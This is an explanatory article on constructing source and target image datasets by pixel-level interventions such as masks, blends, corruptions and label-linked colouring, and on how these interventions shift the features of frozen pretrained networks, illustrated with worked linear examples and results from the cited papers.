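# Altering image pixels to test methods for distribution shift: construction, results on pretrained features, and limits

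## What is a pixel-level intervention, and why build a test from one?

A pixel-level intervention is a deliberate, known change to the pixels of an image. Image classifiers often do worse on images that differ systematically from their training images, for example because they come from another hospital's scanner. Researchers have proposed many methods to limit this drop in performance, and one common way to test them is to create such a difference deliberately. The experimenter changes the pixels in a known set of images by a fixed recipe, then measures how well a classifier trained on one version does on another.

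Chen and Bühlmann (2020) built a simple case in *Domain adaptation under structural causal models*. They made two copies of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits labeled 0 to 9. They painted one region of every image white in the first copy and a different region white in the second. They then drew a random fifth of each copy and gave the methods under test the labels for the first sample only. The methods had to identify the digits in the second sample.

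Each of the two samples is an environment. In *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) define an environment (many papers call it a "domain") as a dataset of examples drawn independently from one probability distribution. The source environment has labels, and the target environment is the one where we want the classifier to perform well. A distribution shift is any difference between source and target in the joint distribution of the image X and its label Y. The usual measure of performance is the target risk, the probability that a classifier mislabels a new example from the target.

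### Kinds of shift

Much of the literature works with two restricted kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes, but P(Y | X), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. Under label shift, the class frequencies change, but P(X | Y), the distribution of images within each class, stays the same. In a second version of their masked test, Chen and Bühlmann also changed the class frequencies by discarding 80% of the target's 3s, 4s, 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. If the ten digits start out equally common, the share of 7s in the target rises from 10% to about 19%, and the share of 3s falls to about 4%.

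The masks fit neither definition well. They change P(X | Y), since moving the white block on a 7 produces a different image. Covariate shift holds only in a nearly trivial sense, because hardly any image could belong to both environments, so there is almost no X at which to compare the two versions of P(Y | X). Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to carry over when the inputs do not overlap.

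Their own test instead concerns spurious correlation, in which a feature goes along with the label in the source for reasons that do not hold in the target. They coloured MNIST digits red or green so that colour agreed with a binary label 80% or 90% of the time in the training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. Chen and Bühlmann's masks create no such correlation, because every image in an environment gets the same mask whatever its digit. The kind of shift also depends on how the colour is assigned. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) describes versions of the coloured digits in which the colour depends on the label, on a hidden factor that also affects the label, or on a rule for selecting images. Only the selection version is a covariate shift, though the images look much alike across versions.

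### How much the method may know about the target

Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, distinguish three tasks by what target data are available in training. In domain generalization there are none, so the method has to be designed for the worst case and often loses accuracy when the actual target is milder. In unsupervised domain adaptation, as in the masked-digit test, training also includes target images without labels. Methods for this task typically try to find a transformation that makes source and target look alike, but without target labels there is no straightforward way to detect when this has gone wrong.

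Semi-supervised domain adaptation adds a few labelled target examples. For linear prediction from d features with squared error, Ha and Chen prove that without source data, a method with n labelled target examples has a worst-case excess error of order d/n (up to a ceiling), however many unlabelled target examples it has. It therefore needs roughly as many labels as features. If the shift has a known form and involves only r dimensions, a method can learn the rest from source data, and the rate improves to about r/n.

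### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose there are two classes and two possible targets with the same images, one with the usual labels and the other with every label swapped. An unsupervised method receives the same source data and unlabelled images in both cases, so it returns the same classifier. If that classifier errs on 5% of the first target, it errs on 95% of the second. Labelled target examples would expose this swap, but Ha and Chen note that when the shift can be arbitrary, a limited number of target labels is generally not enough, even with unlimited source data and unlimited unlabelled target data.

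A target with swapped labels is far-fetched, but adaptation can also fail in less extreme cases. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) examined three assumptions: the unlabelled distributions are similar, some classifier in the family does well on both environments, and P(Y | X) is the same in both. They proved that without the first or without the second, the remaining two do not guarantee success for any algorithm that lacks target labels. The third assumption, covariate shift, is therefore weak on its own, despite its popularity. They also studied reweighting, which gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. For some pairs of tasks that no method can tell apart using its training inputs, reweighting helps a great deal on one task and does serious damage on the other.

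So a usable assumption has to specify what stayed fixed when the source became the target.

### Structural causal models, and the direction of prediction

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of equations, one per variable, that describe how each variable is determined by its causes and random noise. An intervention changes one or more of these equations and leaves the others alone. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) study the smallest interesting case, which has one cause and one effect with independent noise. They also assume that the mechanism producing the effect and the distribution of the cause carry no information about each other, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Causal prediction means predicting the effect from the cause, and anticausal prediction means predicting the cause from the effect.

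A small numerical example makes the difference concrete. Let Y be a number to predict and X a measurement of it:

Y = ε_Y, X = Y + a + ε_X

The noise terms are Gaussian with mean zero, with variance 0.2 for Y and 0.1 for X, and the intervention a is 1 in the source and −1 in the target. This is a mean shift, since every example in an environment moves by the same amount. The best prediction rule is ⅔(X − 1) in the source and ⅔(X + 1) in the target. The source rule's prediction is therefore 4/3 below the best target prediction on every target example, a gap of about three standard deviations of Y. The unlabelled target measurements average 2 lower than the source measurements, so a method can estimate this difference, correct for it, and recover the best target rule without target labels.

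Now reverse the arrow:

X = a + ε_X, Y = X + ε_Y

The target values of X again average 2 lower, but the rule "predict that Y equals X" is correct in both environments, so a method that undoes the displacement makes every prediction 2 too high. The average of X drops by the same amount in both cases, but a method should undo the displacement in the first and leave it in the second. Source data from a single environment may not help to choose between them, because the causal and anticausal descriptions can fit one environment equally well, as Ha and Chen show for linear Gaussian data. The two descriptions then differ only in what they predict under intervention.

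Chen and Bühlmann report the same reversal in examples with three features. They compare a source-only baseline, which is fitted to source data with no adaptation, with domain invariant projection (DIP), which fits the source labels while forcing the projected source and target features to match. In their anticausal example, DIP cuts the mean squared error on the target from 2.600 to 0.086, close to the 0.040 of the best possible linear rule. In their causal example, the baseline is already optimal at 0.200, and DIP raises the error to 16.333. Matching features can also fail when prediction is anticausal. If the average of Y had dropped by 2 in the first pair of equations above, with a unchanged, X would again have averaged 2 lower, and undoing the displacement would have made the predictions worse.

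Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that extra unlabelled inputs contain no information about P(Y | X) in causal prediction but may contain some in anticausal prediction. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) restates this conclusion and cites a meta-analysis of published semi-supervised learning benchmarks that agreed with it.

Digit recognition is usually considered anticausal, meaning that the label causes the image. Schölkopf and colleagues describe a person who intends to write a 7, which sets off a hand movement that leaves the image. But Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with a dialogue in which one of two invented students argues that most image classification is causal, because people produce the labels by looking at the pixels. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) describes the anticausal view as a dominant one and proposes a compromise in which hidden factors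 cause both the image and the label. When labelling errors are rare, this reduces to the anticausal case.

The dispute seems to matter less for altered digits than one might expect. The label existed before the experimenter painted the mask, so the mask can affect X but not Y. As long as the class frequencies stay the same, the original images and their labels also have the same joint distribution in both environments, so one can describe that distribution as drawing a label first and then an image without losing anything. If annotators had labelled the masked images instead, the mask could have affected Y.

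### The feature extractor and the linear classifier

The equations above are linear, but a linear rule on raw pixels recognises digits poorly, so experimenters split a neural network in two. The first part, the feature extractor, is pretrained and kept fixed. It turns an image into a vector of numbers called the last-layer features. The second part, a linear classifier, computes a weighted sum of those numbers for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* points out that almost any image classifier can be divided this way.

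Chen and Bühlmann trained a small network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers on the original, unmasked MNIST images. It reached 98.8% accuracy on the 10,000 unmasked test images. They then kept the feature extractor fixed and applied the adaptation methods to the last-layer features. The methods therefore differ only in how they set the final layer's weights, which keeps the comparison close to the linear theory.

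### What the experimenter gains, and the difficulty that comes with it

One advantage of altering pixels is that it saves labelling. Chen and Bühlmann estimate that annotating the 1.2 million images of a well-known photograph collection takes more than 150 hours of human work, before any checking. A masked digit keeps its original label, and the experimenter can hide the target labels from the method and still use them to score it. But some alterations make the label invalid, since a large enough mask makes a digit unreadable and a 6 turned upside down is a 9.

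The experimenter also knows what caused the shift. In another of Chen and Bühlmann's test cases, product reviews from different categories, nobody knows how the data arose or what differs between environments, so a failure is hard to interpret. The experimenter can also adjust the size of the change. Chen and Bühlmann rotated digits by 10, 30 and 45 degrees, which let them compare a large gap between source and target with a small one.

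Finally, every image exists both with and without the change, so one can pass both versions through the feature extractor and subtract one version's features from the other's. The adaptation methods are not given information about which images match. In the masked test, only about one source image in five had its counterpart in the target sample, assuming the two random draws were independent.

The experimenter specifies the intervention in pixels, but the methods' guarantees concern features. Chen and Bühlmann's main theorems require a mean shift, which adds the same vector to every example in an environment. Painting a region white is not a mean shift even in the pixels, because black pixels jump to the maximum value while pixels already white from a pen stroke don't change. The network then passes the result through several nonlinear layers. Chen and Bühlmann acknowledge that it is not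 clear in advance what kind of intervention a mask produces on the last-layer features, and that their theory applies only so far as a simple shift approximates that intervention.

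## How are source and target datasets made by altering pixels?

The builder of such a pair has to decide which pixels to change, whether every image in an environment gets the same change, whether the change depends on the label, and how strong to make it. The builder may also discard images of some classes, which adds label shift. The main constructions differ as follows:

| Construction | What changes | Same change for every image in an environment? | Linked to the label? | What sets the strength |
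|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked digits | One region | Yes | No | Size and position of the mask |
| Digits blended with photographs | Whole image | No | No | No built-in setting |
| Corrupted photographs | Usually the whole image | Mostly no | No | Five severity levels |
| Coloured digits | Colour | No | Yes | How often colour and label agree |
| Birds on new backgrounds | Everything but the bird | No | Yes | How often background and bird type agree |
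| Digits with six controlled properties | Any of the six | No | If the builder wants | How often two properties occur together |

### Which pixels change

Chen and Bühlmann's masks overwrite one region and leave the rest of the image alone. At the other extreme is MNIST-M, which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built by blending digits with photographs. For each MNIST digit they cut a random patch from a colour photograph, then took the absolute difference at every pixel position (i, j) and colour channel k:

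I_out(i, j, k) = |I_digit(i, j, k) − I_photo(i, j, k)|

Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The black background of a digit is 0, so the photograph shows through unchanged. A white stroke is 1, so each output value there is 1 minus the photograph's value, as in a photographic negative. Neither the stroke nor the background has a constant colour. People can still read the digits easily, but a network trained on ordinary MNIST got only 52% of them right.

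### One change for the whole environment, or a new one for each image

Each digit in MNIST-M gets its own patch, so the change differs from image to image, unlike with a fixed mask. An environment therefore contains a distribution of changes, which methods that assume a mean shift can miss. For example, suppose random noise with mean zero and variance σ² is added independently to each pixel. Ignoring values cut off at black and white, the average image stays the same and the variance of each pixel rises by σ². A method that compares only average pixel values would detect no shift.

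The best-known collection of random changes is probably ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
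- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of the image set. Where possible, the corruption also varies between images at the same severity. For example, no two images have the same fog pattern.

Hendrycks and Dietterich meant these images for testing only. They ask researchers to train networks on clean photographs and discourage training on the corruptions, so their protocol tests domain generalization.

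### Whether the change depends on the label

None of the changes so far depends on what the image shows. Colored MNIST does link the two, and the recipe in *Invariant Risk Minimization* has four steps:

1. Give each digit a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label.
3. Flip the final label with probability p to get a colour number. The value of p is 0.2 and 0.1 in the two training environments and 0.9 in the test environment.
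4. Colour the image red if the colour number is 1 and green if it is 0.

Step 2 adds label noise so that the digit's shape predicts the final label only 75% of the time, less often than colour does in training. A classifier that minimizes training error therefore does best by using colour. Without the noise, shape would predict the label perfectly, and using colour would have much less advantage.

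Selecting which images to keep can produce the same correlation between colour and label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* describes a version in which each digit gets a random colour, regardless of its label. An image then stays in the dataset with probability 1 − ψ if its colour and label agree and ψ if they don't, where ψ is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.9 depending on the environment. This discards about half the images.

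Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to photographs when they made the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They started with bird photographs that came with the species and an exact outline of each bird. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all other species "landbird", then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or natural lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

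In the validation and test sets, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues could arrange this because they made the images themselves, and it gave them enough examples of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them. The balanced validation set also makes tuning easier than usual, since one split off from real training data would be as skewed as that data. For average accuracy, they weight the four combinations of bird and background by their share of the training set, rather than taking a plain average over test images.

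The alteration linked to the label can also be almost invisible to a person. In *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017) trained a network to detect eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities. They recompressed every training image that showed glasses, drawing the JPEG quality setting from a normal distribution with mean 30 and standard deviation 10, and left the other images unchanged. The network's error was 2% on test images with the same link between quality and glasses. When they instead lowered the quality of the test images without glasses, the error was 65%, which is worse than random guessing between the two classes.

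The same pattern held for other properties. A network's error in telling adults from children in drawings of stick figures rose from 3% to 41% when the link between age and movement was reversed. For photographs of horses and elephants, making the horses grey and the elephants reddish brown raised the error from 24% to just over 50%.

What a method should try to match also depends on whether the environment and the label are linked. In *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove that if nothing links the two, features that do not respond to the environment have the same distribution in every environment. If a hidden factor links them, these features are guaranteed to have the same distribution only within each class, so matching the overall distributions can do harm.

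### Conditional variance penalties

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen describe their experiments with a structural causal model in which the label Y causes the image X through two sets of hidden features. The distribution of the core features within each class is the same in every environment, which makes them what other papers call conditionally invariant components. Style features, such as image quality, can change:

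X_style = k(Y, ID, ε) + Δ, X = g(X_core, X_style)

Here ID is the identity of the object (for example, which person is in the photograph), ε is noise, Δ is the intervention, and k and g are unspecified functions.

Their remedy requires at least a few cases where the same object appears in different styles. Put images with the same label and the same identity into a group. If f(x) is the score that the network gives image x, S_j is the j-th of m groups and μ_j is the average score in that group, the conditional variance penalty is

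C = (1/m) Σ_j (1/|S_j|) Σ_{i in S_j} (f(x_i) − μ_j)²

Training minimizes the usual loss plus λC. An image alone in its group adds nothing to the sum. With a large λ, the network has to give nearly the same score to all images in a group, so it cannot rely much on anything that varies within groups.

In the eyeglasses test, grouping photographs of the same person wearing glasses reduced the error under the reversed link from 65% to 28%, but raised the error under the original link from 2% to 13%. When 5,000 images were then paired with recompressed copies of themselves, so that only quality varied within a pair, the error under the reversed link fell to 13%. Adding the same copies to the training data without the penalty made no noticeable difference, because the copies also showed glasses at low quality.

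A researcher who alters pixels can make such copies with almost no effort. For logistic regression, Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen prove that, as the sample grows, an infinitely strong penalty gives the best possible worst-case loss under arbitrarily large style changes. The proof assumes that style enters the image linearly, in which case a fixed Δ produces a mean shift, but JPEG compression doesn't meet this assumption. The eyeglasses result therefore suggests that the penalty can help even when the proof doesn't apply.

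### Controlling several properties at once

In Waterbirds, "land background" covers many differences in colour, texture and brightness. Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues (2021) get finer control in *DiagViB-6* by generating each image from six properties that they can set independently. They reduce an MNIST digit to a silhouette. They make two colours from one hue and two lightness values, and blend them at each pixel according to the brightness of a grey-scale texture, such as wood or brick. They then resize the digit and place it on a grey background of 128 by 128 pixels.

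There are nine positions, six hues, four lightness levels, five sizes, ten shapes and five textures, which makes 54,000 combinations. Most of these classes cover a range of values. "Red", for instance, spans 30 degrees of the colour wheel, so two red digits usually differ slightly in hue.

For each test, Eulig and colleagues choose one property to predict and another to correlate with it, and use three classes of each. In the control condition, all nine combinations are equally common in training. In the most extreme condition, only three combinations appear in training. For example, every 2 is blue, every 4 is red and every 3 is green. The test images show the missing combinations. Other conditions add some of the missing combinations to the training data, or let 5%, 10% or 20% of training images break the pattern. The training set always has 43,740 images.

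### How strong the change is

When the pixel change depends on the label, its strength is mainly the strength of their correlation, and a small difference in that correlation can greatly affect accuracy. Eulig and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image network, to recognize shape when hue was perfectly correlated with it. Accuracy on the combinations missing from training was 0%, but it was 98% when 5% of the training images, about 2,200, broke the correlation. Waterbirds also has 5% counterexamples, but its training set is much smaller, so there are only about 240 of them. The percentage of counterexamples is therefore not enough to judge how hard a test is.

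When the change does not depend on the label, the builder can vary its size, such as the angle of a rotation or the severity of a corruption. But these levels are not comparable across types of change. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To adjust for this, they add up a network's error rates over the five severities of a corruption and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network.

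Another option is to measure how easily a classifier can tell the two environments apart. Ganin and colleagues use the proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error of a classifier trained to separate source from target examples. It is 0 if the classifier only guesses and 2 if it is always right. For fixed masks it should be close to 2 on the raw pixels even if the masks are tiny, because a small white block is enough to identify the environment. The distance therefore measures how detectable a change is, which may have little to do with how much the change harms performance. In tests on product reviews, Ganin and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that the distance was larger for a representation that helped adaptation than for the raw data.

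### Building a masked pair with label shift

Discarding images is the simplest way to add label shift. If class k has share π_k and the builder keeps a fraction r_k of its images, its new share is

π_k r_k / Σ_j π_j r_j

Class proportions can also differ as a by-product of another construction. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) treats Waterbirds as a source and target pair in which *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) finds changes in both the backgrounds and the proportion of waterbirds. With masked digits, the builder can set the two changes separately:

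1. Split the 60,000 MNIST training images at random into a source half and a target half before altering anything, so that no digit appears in both. Keep the originals for later comparison.
2. Choose two regions of equal size in different places. Let m_S be an array that is 1 inside the source region and 0 elsewhere, and define m_T in the same way for the target.
3. With pixel values from 0 to 1, replace each source image x by (1 − m_S)x + m_S, multiplying pixel by pixel. This paints the region white and leaves the rest alone. Do the same to the target images with m_T.
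4. Choose the fraction of each digit to keep in the target, for example 30% of the digits 0 to 4 and all of the digits 5 to 9. Discard images at random within each class. Choosing them by appearance would change the distribution of images within the class as well.
5. Work out the new shares. If each digit starts with about 3,000 target images, 19,500 remain. Each of the digits 0 to 4 now has a share of 4.6%, and each of the others has 15.4%.
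6. Draw 19,500 source images at random, so that the two samples are the same size.
7. Save both environments in the same lossless format. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that storing ImageNet-C as JPEG files adds a slight second corruption to every image, and the eyeglasses test shows that a network can pick up on compression.
8. Hide the target labels from the method and use them only for scoring.

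Two more targets are worth building, one with the new mask and the original class shares, and one with the source mask and the new class shares. If a method fails on the combined target, its results on these two help show whether the mask, the label shift or the combination is responsible.

### Checks before using the data

People should still be able to tell the correct label from the altered image. The simplest test is to show people a sample of altered images at every strength the experiment will use and compare their answers with the labels. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer image representations, leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object.

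A classifier trained on labelled target data should also do well. Otherwise, low accuracy may be due to information lost when the pixels were altered, rather than a failure to adapt. On MNIST-M, Ganin and colleagues' network reached 96% accuracy when trained on labelled target images and 52% when trained only on the source, so an adaptation method could recover roughly 44 points at most.

If the experiment will use a fixed feature extractor, this check has to use the same one. In their control condition, Eulig and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and got 100% accuracy on shape and 77% on texture. When they trained only the final layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy was 83% on shape and 54% on texture (guessing gives 33%). The images contained enough information to identify the shape every time, but a linear classifier on the pretrained features could not recover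 all of that information.

Colored MNIST needs a different version of this check because a classifier trained on labelled images from the test environment could learn the reversed colour rule and score about 90% without using the digit's shape. The useful comparison is a classifier given only grey images. It reached 73.0% in the test environment, close to the 75% limit that label noise sets for any classifier based on shape.

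Even when accuracy on the target is good, there may be no single classifier that does well in both environments. The existence of such a classifier is one of the assumptions that Ben David and colleagues examined. Someone building the datasets can check it by training one classifier on combined labelled data from both environments.

Finally, the alteration alone should not reveal the label unless the builder intends it to. The builder can test this by training a classifier on only the mask, photograph patch, colour or background they added. The classifier should be no more accurate than always guessing the most common class, which gives 15.4% accuracy in the masked target above. In Waterbirds, the background is intentionally linked to the label, and using the background alone gives 95% accuracy in training and 50% on the balanced test set.

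The difference between the altered and original images is not a suitable input for this test. Pixels that were already white do not change, so the difference image contains an outline of any pen stroke under the mask. The test also needs to cover all training environments together, because if two source environments have different masks and different class shares, the mask predicts the label in the pooled data even though it does not predict it within either environment.

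## What does a change of pixels do to a pretrained network's features?

If the feature extractor is linear, a short calculation shows exactly how a pixel-level intervention changes the distribution of the features (the feature-level shift). Real extractors are not linear, but the linear case still shows when a mask produces a mean shift and what a method loses when the mask does not.

### Masks, rotations and brightness under a linear extractor

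Suppose the extractor multiplies an image x, written as a list of pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), by a fixed matrix W. With the mask arrays m_S and m_T from the recipe for masked digits, the two masked versions of the image are

x_S = (1 − m_S)x + m_S, x_T = (1 − m_T)x + m_T

where all products run pixel by pixel. Their features differ by

Wx_T − Wx_S = W[(m_T − m_S)(1 − x)]

If class y has the average image μ_y, its average features therefore move by W[(m_T − m_S)(1 − μ_y)].

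Multiplying out the bracket gives the displacement as W(m_T − m_S) minus W[(m_T − m_S)x]. The first term is the same for every image, while the second depends on how much pen stroke the image has in the two masked regions. The displacement is a pure mean shift if those pixels have the same values in all images, as in an empty corner. It is also one if W happens to cancel the differences between images, though this can't be relied on. Most of an MNIST image is black, so the constant term may well dominate when the masks are near the edge. It should dominate less when they cover the middle, where strokes differ from digit to digit.

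Masking also changes the covariance of the features within class y from WΣ_yWᵀ to WDΣ_yDWᵀ, where Σ_y is the covariance matrix of the pixels within that class and D is the diagonal matrix with the entries of 1 − m on its diagonal. The covariance changes because a pixel that is always white has no variance. Moving the mask from one region to another removes the variance of the pixels it newly covers and restores that of the pixels it uncovers, whereas a mean shift does not change the covariance.

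Rotation by a fixed angle is also linear in the pixels, since each new pixel is a weighted average of old ones. If R is the matrix that rotates the image and I is the identity matrix, the features Wx move by W(R − I)x, which has no constant term. For example, a round 0 hardly changes when it turns by 30 degrees, while a 1 ends up largely on pixels that used to be black. Multiplying the brightness by u changes the features from Wx to uWx, so images with larger features move further.

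### An example with three pixels

Suppose images have three pixels and belong to two equally common classes. The average image is (0, 0.9, 0.2) in class A and (0, 0.1, 0.8) in class B. The source images are unaltered, and every target image has the same pixel painted white (a value of 1). Painting pixel 1 raises it by 1 in both classes, which is a pure mean shift. Painting pixel 2 raises it by an average of 0.1 in class A and 0.9 in class B.

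Now let the extractor compute a single feature, x₂ − x₃, and let the source classifier choose A whenever this feature is positive. With pixel 2 painted white, the class averages are:

| Class | Source | Target | Target after subtracting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The average B image is now on the wrong side of zero. The feature has risen by an average of 0.5 across both classes, which a method can estimate without target labels. Subtracting 0.5 puts both class averages back on the correct sides, but each is now 0.3 from the boundary instead of 0.7.

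Suppose pixels 2 and 3 also vary independently within each class, following a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1. Without the correction, the source classifier mislabels about 98% of B images in the target. With it, the error is about 0.13% for both classes, compared with less than one in a million in the source. The remaining error comes from the lost pixel, not the correction, since no other threshold on this feature would do better.

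If DIP had the three pixels as features and matched only their averages, it would reach the same margin in a different way. It would have to ignore pixel 2, whose average changed, but pixel 3 alone separates the class averages by 0.6.

The correction is less reliable if the class shares also change. If 90% of target images belong to A, the target's average feature is 0.74, and subtracting it leaves class A's average only 0.06 above zero. About 27% of A images then get the wrong label.

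### What the layers of a network add

Neural networks alternate linear steps with nonlinear ones, which can turn a mean shift into a change that differs between images. The most common nonlinear step is the rectifier, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose an alteration lowers the input of one rectifier by 1 in every image. In three images with inputs of 3, 0.5 and −2, the inputs become 2, −0.5 and −3, so the outputs change from 3, 0.5 and 0 to 2, 0 and 0. The outputs fall by 1, 0.5 and 0. Later layers combine the corner of an image with the strokes, so even a mask in an empty corner can fail to produce a mean shift in the last-layer features.

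Some normalisation steps make the displacement depend on the rest of the feature vector. For example, if vectors are scaled to length 1, adding (3, 0) to (3, 4) before scaling changes the result from (0.60, 0.80) to (0.83, 0.55). Adding the same vector to (0, 1) changes the result from (0, 1) to (0.95, 0.32), a move more than three times as long. Layer normalisation, which transformers use, also rescales each vector by its own average and spread. Batch normalisation has less of this effect in a frozen network, because it applies the same stored averages and scales to every image.

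Pooling summarises a feature over positions in the image. Average pooling reduces the effect of a local change. If a mask raises a feature by 1 at four of 49 positions, the pooled value rises by only 0.08. Max pooling keeps the largest value, so a white block has no effect if the image already contains a stronger response elsewhere. Otherwise, the block's response replaces the image's own as the pooled value.

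In a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and represents each by a vector called a token, the attention layers replace each token by a weighted average over all tokens:

output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

Here v_j is computed from token j, and the score s_ij measures how well tokens i and j match. Painting over patch j changes v_j and its scores. It also changes the weights of all the other patches through the sum in the denominator, so how much the output changes depends on the rest of the image.

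### When every image gets its own alteration

Suppose the builder of the three-pixel data paints either pixel 2 or pixel 3 white in each target image, chosen by a coin toss. The average A image then has the feature value 0.8 or −0.1, and the average B image has 0.2 or −0.9. The average over the whole target is 0, as in the source, so a method that compares averages detects no shift. If we ignore variation within the classes, the source classifier gets half the target images wrong, and no single threshold can bring the error below 25%, because the four values alternate between the classes.

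Choosing an alteration at random for each image generally produces a mixture of shifts. Suppose alteration k has probability p_k and shifts every image's features by d_k. Then the mean of the features moves by d̄ = Σ_k p_k d_k, and their covariance grows by Σ_k p_k (d_k − d̄)(d_k − d̄)ᵀ. A mean-shift correction can remove d̄ but not the added covariance.

The cost of that covariance depends on its direction, as Cao, Nghiem and colleagues (2026) prove in *Renormaly*. They study detectors that use the features of a frozen network to tell defective objects from normal ones. In their Gaussian model, both classes have covariance Σ, their means differ by a vector a, and the alteration adds independent noise with mean m and covariance Σ_n. The best possible detector does as well as before if and only if

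Σ_n Σ⁻¹ a = 0

The best linear classifier uses the direction Σ⁻¹a, so the condition requires the noise to have no variance in that direction. The condition does not depend on the mean m. For example, if a single feature has standard deviation 1 and class means 4 apart, the best threshold misclassifies 2.3% of images. Adding noise with standard deviation 1 raises this to 7.9%, but adding a million to the feature's value for every image leaves it at 2.3% once the threshold is moved by the same amount.

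Cao and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if the altered features depend only on the original features and independent noise, the best detector on altered images cannot beat the best one on the originals. Pairs of masked digits may not satisfy this condition. The target images show the region that the source mask hides, so their features can contain information missing from the source features.

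### Linear maps between original and altered features

A mean shift is a very simple relation between the features of an image and those of its altered version. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, tested a more flexible one. They call an extractor φ equivariant under an alteration g if some map M_g predicts the new features from the old for every image:

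φ(gx) ≈ M_g φ(x), for example with M_g φ(x) = Aφ(x) + b

If A is the identity matrix, this is a mean shift by b. If b is also zero, the features do not change, so the extractor is invariant to the pixel change. Lenc and Vedaldi point out that some map always exists when φ loses no information, so the useful finding is that a simple one works.

For some masks, no function maps the original features to the altered ones. In the three-pixel example, an image with x₂ = x₃ = 0.5 and an image with x₂ = x₃ = 0.1 both have the feature value 0. After pixel 2 turns white, their values are 0.5 and 0.9, so the new value can't be computed from the original one.

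Lenc and Vedaldi flipped, rescaled and rotated ImageNet photographs. They kept AlexNet fixed, inserted a linear map after the filters of one of its five convolutional layers, and trained the map to restore correct classification of the altered images. The map moved features to their new positions and mixed the channels (the outputs of the different filters). They also counted how many channels they could treat as approximately invariant without losing much accuracy.

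| Position of the map | Error, horizontal flip | Error, 90° rotation | Invariant channels, horizontal flip | Invariant channels, 90° rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 44% | 75% | | |
| Layer 1 | 43% | 44% | 54% | 44% |
| Layer 2 | 45% | 46% | 51% | 11% |
| Layer 3 | 45% | 47% | 62% | 31% |
| Layer 4 | 44% | 49% | 89% | 26% |
| Layer 5 | 44% | 53% | over 99% | 22% |

The error on unaltered photographs was 43%. Relative to that baseline, a linear map at layer 1 undid nearly all the damage from a 90-degree rotation, while one at layer 5 left about a third of it. Horizontal flips needed no correction.

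This is encouraging for simple models of feature-level shifts, but it is weak evidence about mean shifts. The maps rearranged and mixed features, and training them required labels for the altered images. Lenc and Vedaldi also tested only the convolutional layers, while adaptation methods usually work on last-layer features. The trend in the table suggests that those would be harder to correct.

In deeper layers, the maps that best reproduced the features did not give the best classification. A small error in predicting the features can still affect classification if it lies in a direction the classifier uses.

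*What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) distinguishes two ways for a network to become equivariant, which are learning features that are each invariant and learning groups of features that are equivariant together. In such a group, a detector of horizontal edges and a detector of vertical edges could swap values when the image turns by 90 degrees, and adding a fixed vector cannot undo the swap. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) takes an information-theoretic approach to measuring these properties.

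### How far the features move

In *Conditional Distributional Treatment Effects*, Jain and Luedtke (2026) passed altered MNIST digits through a frozen encoder, a setting close to the adaptation experiments. They trained the encoder, a network based on ResNet-18 with only five features in its last layer, on 25,000 digits and used the other 45,000 for their experiment. They multiplied each image's brightness by a random factor between 0.2 and 1.8, capping values at white. They also rotated some images by about 20 degrees, with the angle depending on the original image's features.

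A linear classifier on the five features got over 98% of unaltered test digits right, but only about 92% of rotated ones. Jain and Luedtke say the effect of their rotations varies with the image and is "not limited to a mean shift". This follows from how they chose the angles, but they did not measure how much of the effect was a mean shift. They were testing a statistical method meant to detect any difference between distributions. One version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance that reflects differences in mean, spread or shape.

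The missing measurement is easy to define. Let Δ be the displacement of one image's features, Δ̄ the average over all images, Δ̄_y the average over class y, and π_y the share of that class. Then

E‖Δ‖² = ‖Δ̄‖² + Σ_y π_y‖Δ̄_y − Δ̄‖² + E‖Δ − Δ̄_Y‖²

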